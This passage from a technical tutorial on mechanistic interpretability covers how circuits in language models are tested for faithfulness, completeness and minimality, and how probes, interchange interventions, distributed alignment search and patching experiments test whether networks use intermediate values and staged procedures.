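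### Does the circuit reproduce the behaviour?

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything outside it is disabled. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, uses a normalised score:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the logit difference, *C* the circuit, *N* the full network and ∅ the network with every component disabled. If the full network scores 4, the disabled network 0 and the circuit 3, then *f* = 3/4 = 0.75. A circuit that leaves out the heads that make the right name less likely might score 5, giving *f* = 1.25. That is a good result if the aim is to find the components that help, but if the aim is to explain how the network works, 1.25 is as far from the target of 1 as 0.75 is.

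The score also depends on how components are disabled. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, a value that may never occur in normal use. Later components may rely on the activation's usual average, and Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many prompts, which removes what varies between them and keeps what doesn't. If every prompt in the average repeats a name, the average still carries the information that a name was repeated. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging over versions of their prompts with three unrelated names. Resampling uses the activation from the partner prompt, so each value is realistic, but it keeps whatever the two prompts share.

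Changing the partner alone can change the result. Take a circuit that leaves the network undecided between Mary and John, with a logit difference of 0. If the partner prompts contain unrelated names, the fully disabled network is also undecided, and *f* = 0. If they swap Mary and John instead, the disabled network prefers John by 4, and the same circuit gets

$$f = \frac{0 - (-4)}{4 - (-4)} = 0.5$$

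The type of ablation also makes a large difference in practice. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how often their circuits gave the right token. Average accuracy across the five models ranged from 42% to 96% with resampling and from 14% to 68% with mean ablation. With zero ablation, the larger models fell to near chance. ACDC had found these circuits with resampling, so the comparison favours resampling. But on two small hand-programmed networks, Conmy and colleagues recovered the circuits perfectly with zero ablation and poorly with resampling.

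### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues report that their circuit achieves 87% of the network's performance, because its logit difference is within 0.46 of the network's 3.56. But when they disabled all three name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete, because the network may contain backups. Suppose a network runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one of them. Either circuit is perfectly faithful, but an account that includes only one would wrongly predict that the network fails when that circuit does. For a circuit to be complete, removing any set of its components from both the circuit and the full network should leave the two with similar scores.

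A circuit of 26 heads has too many possible sets of heads to test them all. Wang and colleagues found small mismatches between the circuit and the full network when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets with a mismatch of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. They also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads and the heads that work against the right name. Selecting by faithfulness alone would favour this smaller circuit, which differed from the full network by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, but random removals showed much more easily that it was incomplete.

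Minimality requires every component in the circuit to matter. A backup head makes no difference while the main heads work, so Wang and colleagues allowed themselves to disable other components before testing each one. Removing any component then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low bar.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned such requirements into statistical tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit should do better than the full network on about half the prompts (40% to 60%). In the independence test, the scores of what remains after removing the circuit should be unrelated to the full network's scores. In the minimality test, removing a connection from the circuit should usually do more damage than removing one from a random path added to the circuit for comparison.

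Two circuits that researchers had programmed into networks by hand passed all three tests. An induction circuit from a small model passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions passed only the minimality test. The indirect-object circuit and the later-years circuit failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the later-years circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

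A circuit that fails these tests may still be useful. The equivalence test counts only whether the circuit or the whole model scores higher on each prompt, so a circuit that is slightly worse on every prompt fails as badly as a useless one. In a looser comparison, both failed circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real one.

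### Comparing the search methods

*MIB* compares methods instead of single circuits by having each method produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections. One of its two scores is the average distance between *f* and 1 across these sizes, so lower is better and zero is perfect. The table shows this score for the indirect-object task in two models, a multiple-choice task, and ARC's harder set of school science questions.

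| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | ARC, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
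| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run |

Integrated gradients did best on average over all the benchmark's tasks. Methods that select whole components did badly, since selecting a component includes all its connections. Exact patching, which the gradient methods approximate, did surprisingly poorly on Qwen. One reason may be that it was so slow that fewer prompts could be used. Another is that the exact effects of single connections don't predict what happens when thousands of them are disrupted together.

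The ranking doesn't carry over to every setting. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits chosen by integrated gradients, when matched in size to ACDC's, recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the larger models tested, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC's. Gradient methods rank connections one by one, so the top-ranked ones may not all join up. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

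### One task, many circuits

Instability is a problem for any claim about "the circuit" for a task. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured it on a copying task much like induction. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The network should continue with the target word. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands in the training data, or from a mixture of all four, which gave five conditions. They ran ACDC on three sets of prompts per condition in each of five models, producing 75 circuits.

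By the usual standards these were good circuits. Each beat 100 random circuits of the same size, and removing the circuit left the model with an accuracy of at most 0.44%. But the circuits differed a great deal. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. The gap is small but statistically reliable, and circuits for rare words were also larger. Someone could easily have concluded from these differences that the network copies rare and common words in different ways.

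Average accuracy fell by only 2 to 3 percentage points when each circuit was tested on the other bands, which counts against that conclusion. In all but the smallest model, the connections that ACDC chose in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all the accuracy missing when only those common to all five were kept. The common core includes most of the previous-token and induction heads expected under the standard account of copying.

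In the largest model, however, circuits for common words reached only 71.7% on rare ones, while circuits for rare words reached 92.1% on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, because the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the common-word circuits' connections. Results from a second task, making verbs agree with their subjects, support this explanation. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger there, and in four of the five models the imbalance was reversed. The researchers then trained small networks to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. Exhaustive searches of tiny networks have also found many circuits that work equally well.

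The results also depend on which connections the test keeps. Many studies keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections, including those the search rejected. When the circuit consisted of the connections common to all five conditions, keeping the rejected connections as well raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% comes from a similar test, in which they disabled the heads outside the circuit but kept all connections between the remaining heads. This figure supports their choice of heads, but the evidence for the connections they identified between those heads comes from path patching.

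### Where the work happens and what the work is

Even a circuit that passes all these tests identifies only the components and connections that the behaviour needs. Wang and colleagues' data show that these may not carry out the step-by-step procedure used to describe them. They added a middle sentence about Mary to some prompts, so that both names occurred twice. Following the three written steps would remove both names and leave nothing to output. GPT-2 small still assigned Mary a higher probability than the other name in about 77% of cases, down from 99.3%. The drop confirms that the network relies on repetition, but it evidently does something more graded than deleting repeated names.

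The same component can also do different things on different prompts. Franco and colleagues (2026, cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues) traced the indirect-object task prompt by prompt and found that a single name-mover head can carry entirely different signals depending on the sentence's structure.

The same gap exists for the arithmetic task from the previous section. On the input (3, 4, 5), a faithful, complete and minimal circuit might show that one component combines the first two numbers and passes information to another component, which brings in the third number. It would not show whether the first component passes on the running value 13, the product 12, or the 3 and the 4 as separate numbers.

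## Testing whether the intermediate values are used

Researchers can read values from the first component's activations to find out whether it passes on 13, 12, or the 3 and the 4 separately. They can also change the activations and check whether the answer changes as the procedure predicts. Reading is easier, so it usually comes first, but it can find a value that the network holds without using.

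### Reading values from activations

To train a probe for s₂, researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations at one place, and fit a simple model that predicts s₂ from those activations. They then test the probe on inputs they left out of the fit. For numbers, the usual score is R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Most probes are linear, because a more flexible one could decode the 3 and the 4 separately and compute s₂ itself.

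The logit lens, which needs no training, takes the residual stream at some layer and converts it into scores for the tokens in the vocabulary, skipping the remaining layers. If "Japan" scores highest halfway through the sushi question, the stream at that point probably represents Japan. The method misses values that the network stores in a form unlike its output tokens. Patchscopes instead copies the activation into a second prompt designed to make the network name or describe what the activation represents. This can recover more because the network's later layers convert the activation into words, but those layers can also add information. If the activation represented only sushi, the later layers might retrieve Japan from it.

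A good probe score means little without controls. One control is to train the same kind of probe on the raw inputs, which shows how well the value can be predicted without the network. Another is to train it on activations from a network with the same architecture but random weights. A third is a control task, in which the probe has to predict arbitrary labels, such as a random number assigned to each word in the vocabulary. If the probe does almost as well on these labels as on the real value, it is probably memorising.

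Probes can partly succeed even on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment with 300 sentences from film reviews and an untrained version of BERT. A simple probe could still tell positive from negative reviews with some success. (The title refers to neuroscientists who found apparent brain responses in a dead salmon because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons.) Random layers mix their inputs in many ways, and a probe can pick out a mixture that happens to correlate with the value. The paper therefore recommends repeating every analysis on a randomised network and comparing the results. For narrower comparisons, researchers can reset a single block or use a partly trained network.

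Even a probe that passes every control shows only a correlation between the activations and the value. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that makes this easy to see. It copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden units, which hold *x*, 0 and *x*:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

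A probe can read *x* perfectly from the first unit. But that unit has a weight of 0, so we could set it to any number without changing the output. Geiger and colleagues argue from a similar example that probes can't measure causal roles at all, because a probe never changes anything in the network.

### Swapping a value

An interchange intervention, such as the swap of s₂ in the arithmetic example, does change something. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of input pairs on which network and procedure agree after the swap, is

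$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{X\leftarrow s}(b) = A_{X\leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]$$

Here *P* is the set of pairs, each with a base *b* and a source *s*. *N* and *A* are the network's and the procedure's answers after the swap, and *X* is the intermediate value being tested. The bracket is 1 if the answers agree and 0 otherwise.

Much of the research on this method uses the hierarchical equality task, which extends the first section's example from four binary inputs to four arbitrary objects. The answer is true if (a = b) = (c = d), meaning that both pairs match or neither does. It is therefore true for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) but false for (A, B, C, C). The obvious procedure is again to compare the objects in each pair and then compare the two results.

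Suppose the base is (A, A, B, B) and the source is (C, D, E, F). The answer is true for both, because both pairs match in the base and neither matches in the source. If we replace only the base's left-pair result with the source's, the procedure has one mismatch and one match, so it predicts false. If the network also outputs false, the swap must have changed its answer, and it can't have simply copied the source's answer, which was true.

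A base-source pair is less informative if the left pair matches in both inputs, because the swap then shouldn't change the answer. If half the base-source pairs are like this, a site that the network ignores still gets an IIA of 50%. An IIA of 70% may therefore be unimpressive for a task with only two answers, and any IIA should be compared with a baseline.

### Learning which directions to swap

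Swapping individual neurons can fail even when the procedure is right, because a network may spread one value over many neurons and use each neuron for several values. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a small network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where each input is 0 or 1. Its two hidden units and output are approximately

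$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \quad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2, \quad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

The network answers true if *o* is above zero, which happens only on (1, 1), where *o* is about 0.08.

Suppose the candidate procedure stores the two inputs separately and then combines them. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first stored value should make the answer true. The first layer only rotates the input by 20 degrees, so h₁ mixes the two inputs. If we rotate the hidden activations back, swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, *o* becomes 0.08 and the network answers true. If we instead assume that h₁ holds the first value and swap it directly, *o* becomes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers false and the procedure seems to have failed.

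In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns it. Researchers choose a layer and a number of coordinates, then rotate the activations, swap the chosen coordinates and rotate back:

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\big[(I-P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

*R* is the rotation, and *P* keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The chosen coordinates form a subspace, a set of directions in the activations. The network continues from *h*\*, and the researchers compare its answer with the procedure's prediction. Gradient descent then adjusts *R* to make the two agree more often, without changing the network's weights.

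The rotation and the choice of coordinates make up an alignment map, which translates activations into the procedure's variables. The map here is linear, which matters because a sufficiently flexible non-linear map can make the test much too easy to pass. Even a linear search has a lot of freedom and looks for a rotation that makes the procedure succeed, so researchers need to test the result on pairs they did not use in the search.

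### Hierarchical equality

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a plain three-layer feed-forward network on hierarchical equality, with a random vector for each object. It answered perfectly, even for objects it had never seen, so it wasn't using a lookup table of whole inputs. They then used DAS to test several candidate procedures that all give the right answers but have different intermediate values. The table shows the IIA for layers of 16 neurons and an intervention size of 8.

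| Intermediate value | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each of the two pairs matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The first layer fits the two-comparison procedure perfectly. By the second layer the fit has almost disappeared, perhaps because the network has begun to combine the two results. Searching over groups of individual neurons reached only 0.60, so a researcher who didn't use the rotation would probably have rejected the right procedure. These figures are weakened by coming from the same pairs used to learn the rotation and by being the best of three runs.

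As in the arithmetic example, even with a perfect score, the site could hold either the result or the raw inputs, here *a* and *b*, for a later layer to compare. To check, Geiger and colleagues learned a second rotation inside the subspace and looked for a part that holds the identity of the first object. The best IIA was 0.51, so they found no such part. The first layer apparently compares the objects and passes on only whether they match.

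The same check gave the opposite result for a language model. Geiger and colleagues used a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". A negation in the sentences reverses the implication. The candidate procedure determines whether the first word implies the second, checks for a negation, and combines the two results. DAS found an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9. But the subspace for the relation between the words could be split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT had apparently represented both words there without yet computing the relation between them. Without the second check, the IIA of 1.00 would have seemed to be good evidence that BERT had already computed that relation.

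Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which perform at chance on the equality task. DAS couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because it had much more random structure to search. They interpreted these results as a sign that DAS cannot build a new behaviour from nothing. That's reasonable for networks of the size they analysed, but language models have far larger hidden layers.

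### A price range in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a 2023 language model with 7 billion parameters. Their version of DAS also learns how many coordinates to swap. Each prompt gave a price range and an amount, and told the model to say yes only if the amount fell within the range. Alpaca answered 85% of these prompts correctly. Wu and colleagues compared four candidate procedures and a baseline that used a random rotation instead of the learned one.

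| Intermediate value | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| That, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range as a whole | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

An example shows what the two better procedures predict. Suppose the range is 2.00 to 6.00, the base amount is 1.00 and the source amount is 8.00. Both amounts are outside the range, so the answer to both prompts is no. But the source amount is above the lower limit and the base amount is below the upper limit. Replacing the base's result for the first comparison with the source's should therefore make the model say yes, while copying the whole amount would leave the answer at no.

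The highest IIA is biased upward because it is the best value over many layers, token positions and three runs. Wu and colleagues therefore ran the same search on a language model with random weights. The search reached an IIA of up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%). They also found directions that made this model favour the words "dog" and "give" in place of yes and no, so the search can find ways to steer a model that has learned nothing.

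The difference between the models appeared when the researchers reused the learned rotations in new settings. The random model's IIA fell to zero in every such test. In Alpaca, a rotation learned on the range 5.49 to 8.49 worked equally well on the range 2.51 to 5.51, with an IIA of 0.95. Other rotations kept an IIA of 0.83 when the researchers put unrelated text before the instruction or asked for "True" and "False" instead of yes and no. These transfers are better evidence than the original scores, since a rotation that merely exploited accidental structure should not keep working after such changes.

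Alpaca thus appears to compare the amount with each limit and then combine the results. The two comparisons don't depend on each other, so the procedure has only two levels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only the procedures they had thought of, and that even an IIA of 100% would not rule out other correct descriptions.

### Causal scrubbing and circuit probing

Causal scrubbing, the method behind the test of induction heads in the first section, also swaps activations, but only where the hypothesis predicts that the swap makes no difference. In the arithmetic example, the inputs (3, 4, 5) and (1, 12, 9) both have s₂ = 13. If a site holds only s₂, replacing its activation on the first input with its activation on the second should leave the answer at 16. Researchers make all such swaps throughout the network at once and measure how much of its performance remains.

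This tests the whole hypothesis, including the claim that everything left out of it is irrelevant. But a vague hypothesis can pass more easily than a precise one. If the hypothesis is only that the site holds both x₁ and x₂, the site can be filled only with values from inputs that begin with 3 and 4, which disturbs the network less. If the hypothesis is that everything in the network matters, no swaps are allowed, so performance doesn't change. A good result is therefore stronger evidence when the hypothesis permits many swaps.

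Circuit probing is a method for finding the weights that compute a value. Researchers train a mask that switches off some of the weights in one component, such as an MLP, so that the output of the remaining weights is similar for inputs with the same s₂ and different for inputs with different s₂. Then they remove the remaining weights from the full network. If the network uses those weights to compute s₂ and needs s₂, performance should fall more than when they remove the same number of random weights. This test provides causal evidence, which an ordinary probe does not. It doesn't show what the next stage does with s₂, which an interchange intervention tests.

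### Patches that open an unused route

Interchange interventions also have a problem when researchers swap a direction they found by optimisation. Makelov and colleagues built their copying network to demonstrate it. The first hidden unit tracks *x* but has no influence on the output. The second could influence the output but is always 0, so neither affects the output in a normal run.

Now take *x* = 1 as the base and *x* = 5 as the source, and swap the direction halfway between these two units. The base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5). Their difference along this direction is (2, 2, 0), so the patched activation is (3, 2, 1) and the output is

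$$0\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 = 5$$

This is what a swap of *x* should produce, so the direction would get a perfect IIA. But the patch works by using the variation in the first unit to switch on the second. The third unit, which normally carries *x*, still holds 1.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report one in GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object circuit, the inhibition heads pass the name movers the position to avoid. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a single direction that carries the position, once in this MLP and once in the residual stream. They then patched along each direction and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name (a reduction above 100% reverses the average preference)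 and how often it changed the answer.

| What the patch replaces | Preference reduced by | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

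Replacing the whole MLP activation copies everything the layer holds about the source, yet it slightly increases the preference for the right name, while replacing just one direction in the activation nearly halves it. Most of that reduction disappears when the part of the direction that cannot affect the rest of the network is removed. These results fit the account of the copying network well. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of this MLP's activations have no effect on its output, so many such directions can exist.

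Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because they regard the effect as an ordinary fact about how networks represent things across many neurons. They argue that the test that removes the ignored part of a direction can also rule out good explanations. They apply it to the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries *x*. The output depends on 2h₂ + h₃, so even this unit's direction has a part that the output weights ignore. Wu and colleagues calculate that a patch without this part gives 1.8, while the full patch gives 5.

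That figure depends on how one scales the patch. Removing the ignored part shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues use it at that shorter length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a direction of length 1. At that length, the patched activation is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the third unit passes the test. But the supposedly illusory direction passes too, because removing the ignored part leaves the same direction in both cases. The test therefore can't separate the two in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test, though not for the reason they give. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the copying network, since a rotation of its hidden layer can swap the two directions. They argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

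The two sides also disagree about what counts as an effect. Wu and colleagues consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything. They point out that a reduction of about 50% in the preference can be a very small change in probability, such as a fall from 0.505 to 0.5025 for the right name. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their own paper that several components often share one signal. If one direction reliably removes half of the preference, three like it would together change the answer.

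Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, which used facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned a direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction might only produce one particular answer, and would probably not work for other facts.

Much of this dispute is about terminology, since Wu and colleagues' own runs gave an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original figures. Someone testing for a staged procedure needs to know whether the network normally uses the value at the patched site. Getting the right answer after a swap doesn't establish this, as the copying network shows. Two further checks help: patching the whole component, and comparing the patched direction with what later components read. Makelov and colleagues did the second check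 for the residual stream. Without optimising for the model's answers, they worked out which direction most shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. Patching that direction changed 45.1% of the answers, so the evidence for the residual stream doesn't come only from the optimised search.

### A readable quotient that the output does not read

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, applied both kinds of test to one network and got opposite answers. They trained transformers to find a single digit of a number written in another base. The input is a number *N* from 0 to 999, a base *B* from 2 to 30, and a digit position *D*, counted from the right starting at 0. The answer is

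$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For example, 194 in base 5 is 1234, and the digit at position 2 is 2. The formula first computes 5² = 25, then divides 194 by 25 to get 7.76, rounds that down to 7, and takes 7 mod 5, which is 2.

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer networks from different random starting weights. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases that were not in the training data, so they were not just looking up memorized examples. They could still be using a method that works only within the trained range.

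They first trained linear probes on the residual streams for each quantity in the formula. The first three were easiest to read at the token for *D*, the last part of the prompt before the output marker. There, a probe read *B*ᴰ with an R² of 1.00 after layer 0, the first layer, and the quotient, both before and after rounding, with an R² of 0.96 at layer 2. The final answer was easiest to read at the output positions in the last layer, with an R² of 0.94. The quantities thus became most readable in the order of the formula, each in a plausible place.

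The controls gave mixed results. A regression predicting the quotient directly from *N*, *B* and *D* reached an R² of only 0.50, which suggests that the network contributes a good deal. But some of the quantities were almost as readable before training as after it. Training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect score for *B*ᴰ at layer 0, but at most 33% for the quotient, at layer 6. A regression on three plain numbers is also a rather weak control, because the network receives each digit as a separate token and can mix the digits in many ways even with random weights.

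Darade and Thorat then tested whether the output positions use what the probes had found. They blocked attention from the output positions to the *D* position, in one set of layers at a time. Blocking it in layer 0 had no effect, but blocking it in layers 0 and 1 cut accuracy to 73%, and blocking it in all ten layers cut accuracy to 32%. Blocking layers 4 to 9 barely reduced accuracy, and blocking layers 2 to 9 left it at 91%, but blocking layers 1 to 9 cut it to 35%. Attention in layer 1 reads the stream as layer 0 left it, so the output depends most on what the *D* position holds very early. The quotient was readable early too, so this result alone doesn't rule out that the output uses it.

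In the decisive experiment, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that the output positions in every layer read from the *D* position with those from a second input, the donor. They left everything else in the run unchanged, including the residual stream at the *D* position. Each donor differed from the original input in only one of *N*, *B* and *D*, and had a different answer.

The example of 194 in base 5 shows why this distinguishes the accounts. If the route carries the rounded quotient, a donor with *N* = 219 should replace 7 with 8 and change the answer from 2 to 3. If it carries only *D*, the answer should stay at 2. The table gives both predictions for three possible donors, with Darade and Thorat's results for donors of each kind.

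| Donor | If the route carries the quotient | If the route carries only *D* | Result over all test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N* = 219 | 8 mod 5 = 3 | 2 | original answer in 100% of cases |
| *B* = 6 | 5 mod 5 = 0 | 2 | original answer in 100% of cases |
| *D* = 1 | 38 mod 5 = 3 | 3 | donor's answer in 99.84% of cases |

The last row shows that the patch works and that the route matters, but both accounts predict this result. The first two rows are evidence against the output positions using the quotient from the *D* position. The second is also evidence against their using *B*ᴰ from there, because a donor with base 6 would then have replaced 25 with 36. So although a probe can read the quotient at the *D* position almost perfectly, the output positions take only the digit position from there.

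The staged calculation could still happen elsewhere in the prompt. Darade and Thorat therefore ran a search much like ACDC, except that they blocked attention between pairs of positions instead of patching it. The circuits they found kept about 28% of the possible connections between positions and still reached 93.40% accuracy. In these circuits, *N*, *B* and *D* travel to the output positions along mostly separate routes. Of the 18 connections that appeared in any of the three networks' circuits, 17 appeared in all three. When they varied the search thresholds, Darade and Thorat found no stable connection that brought the three quantities together before the output. This kind of search finds one sufficient circuit, and others may exist, but the result agrees with the patching.

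Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine *N*, *B* and *D*. Attention and MLPs operate at those positions in every layer, so the network could calculate *B*ᴰ, divide and take the remainder there. The experiments therefore exclude a staged calculation in which the prompt positions compute the quotient and pass it to the output, but not one carried out at the output positions themselves.

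## Testing the order of the stages

Swapping a single value, as in the tests so far, can show that a network uses it. A staged procedure also makes claims about the links between values, and testing those takes at least two intermediate values. We can get a second one by adding a fourth number to the arithmetic example from Liang and Pan's task. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2),

$$s_2 = 3\cdot 4 + 1 = 13, \qquad s_3 = 13\cdot 5 + 1 \to 16, \qquad s_4 = 16\cdot 2 + 1 = 33$$

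If a network follows the step-by-step procedure, it computes 16 from 13, and 13 affects the answer only through 16. A small parallel scan gives the same answer without using 16. It computes 13 from the first two numbers and, at the same time, combines the updates for 5 and 2 into "multiply by 10 and add 3". Applying this combined update to 13 gives 133, which also reduces to 33.

### Changing one stage and measuring the next

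Suppose we set s₂ to 15. If the circuit works step by step, s₃ becomes 26, as in the earlier swap, and the answer is 26·2 + 1 = 53, which reduces to 3. The scan gives 15·10 + 3 = 153, which also reduces to 3. Because both accounts give the same answer, we have to measure s₃ itself to tell them apart, for instance with a probe trained on ordinary runs. If the circuit follows the step-by-step procedure, the probe should read 26.

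Measuring the next stage also detects effects that don't reach the output, because different running values can lead to the same answer. For example, setting s₂ to 18 changes s₃ to 41 but leaves the answer at 33.

In the induction circuit, the next stage is not a number but the position the second head attends to. As evidence for the two-stage account, *Algorithmic Mode* cites the finding that patching the first head's output disrupts this attention. The paper also proposes a timing rule: corrupting an early stage should damage the next one, and corrupting the next one directly should have a larger effect. The second half of this rule is doubtful, because in the arithmetic example, setting s₂ to 15 has exactly the same effect on the answer as setting s₃ to 26.

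The clearest result of this kind comes from looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such models to simulate Mealy machines, which read symbols one at a time, updating their state and producing an output with each symbol. The prompt contained the machine's full transition table and 32 symbols, and the model applied its two-layer block 32 times. The state after symbol *k* first became readable at position *k* after loop *k*.

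Zhou and colleagues then replaced the vector at position 8 after loop 8 with the one from a second input. The two inputs had the same machine and the same symbols after position 8, but different states at position 8. If each later position builds on the one before it, the model should continue exactly as the machine would from the second input's state. This continuation differed from the original one in 237 of 256 pairs of inputs. For all 237 pairs, each of ten models followed the new continuation at all 24 remaining positions.

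Positions 1 to 7 still held the first input's symbols and states, so any route from them that bypassed position 8 should have disturbed the continuation, but the continuation was not disturbed. The timing is regular partly because training included shorter inputs with one loop per symbol, which required state *k* to be readable at loop *k*. But training did not require the model to compute each state from the one before.

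### Holding the next stage fixed

A probe might read 26 even if the network never uses s₃. To test whether s₂ affects the answer through s₃, we change s₂ again but hold s₃ at its original value. Any remaining effect on the answer bypasses s₃.

| Intervention | Answer, step by step | Answer, scan |
|---|---|---|
| Set s₂ to 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Set s₂ to 15 and hold s₃ at 16 | 33 | 3 |
| Set s₃ to 26 and leave s₂ at 13 | 3 | 33 |

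The accounts predict different answers in the second row. The third row is a necessary control, because an answer of 33 in the second row could also mean that the intervention on s₂ had failed. If setting s₂ alone gives 3, setting s₃ alone gives 3, and holding s₃ restores 33, the step-by-step account is hard to reject for these inputs.

Holding a value fixed is harder in a network than on paper. If the network keeps two copies of s₃ and we hold only one, the other still changes to 26, which looks like a bypass. We can also hold too much. A position's residual stream still contains what earlier layers wrote, so restoring the whole stream after s₃ appears can also restore the old value of s₂, which would block the bypass we are looking for. It's therefore better to hold only the component or direction that carries s₃.

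Changing s₂ may also affect the answer through more than one route. If the change lowers the original answer's score by 4 points, but by only 1 point when s₃ is held fixed, then about a quarter of the effect bypasses s₃, assuming the effects of the routes add up.

### Finding the layers where a value is read

The same patch can be repeated at one layer after another. Patching s₂ should change the answer to 3 only after the network has computed s₂ and before the next stage has read it. Patching s₃ should start to work at about that later point. In the scan, patching s₂ works until the final step, and patching s₃ never works.

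A probe can't show this hand-over, because s₂ may stay readable in the residual stream long after the model has stopped using it. The patch must change only what one layer reads from the stream at the site, or it will also change what later layers read.

Researchers can also block the route a value travels without changing the value itself, for instance by preventing one position from attending to another. Blocking the route in only one layer may have no effect if the network can read the value in another, so they block layers cumulatively, in one run from the first layer up and in another from the last layer down.

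Suppose the next stage can read s₂ in layers 6, 7 and 8, and any one of them is enough. Blocking more and more layers from the bottom up does no harm until layer 8 is included, and doing so from the top down does no harm until layer 6 is included. If the stage needs all three, the upward sweep does harm once it reaches layer 6, and the downward sweep once it reaches layer 8. Together, the two sweeps show where the reading happens and whether it is redundant. In Darade and Thorat's digit network, both sweeps pointed to layer 1, although later layers could partly make up for its loss. Information can also travel through a third position, so a harmless block doesn't prove that the network never uses the value.

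### Permutations, one at a time or in groups

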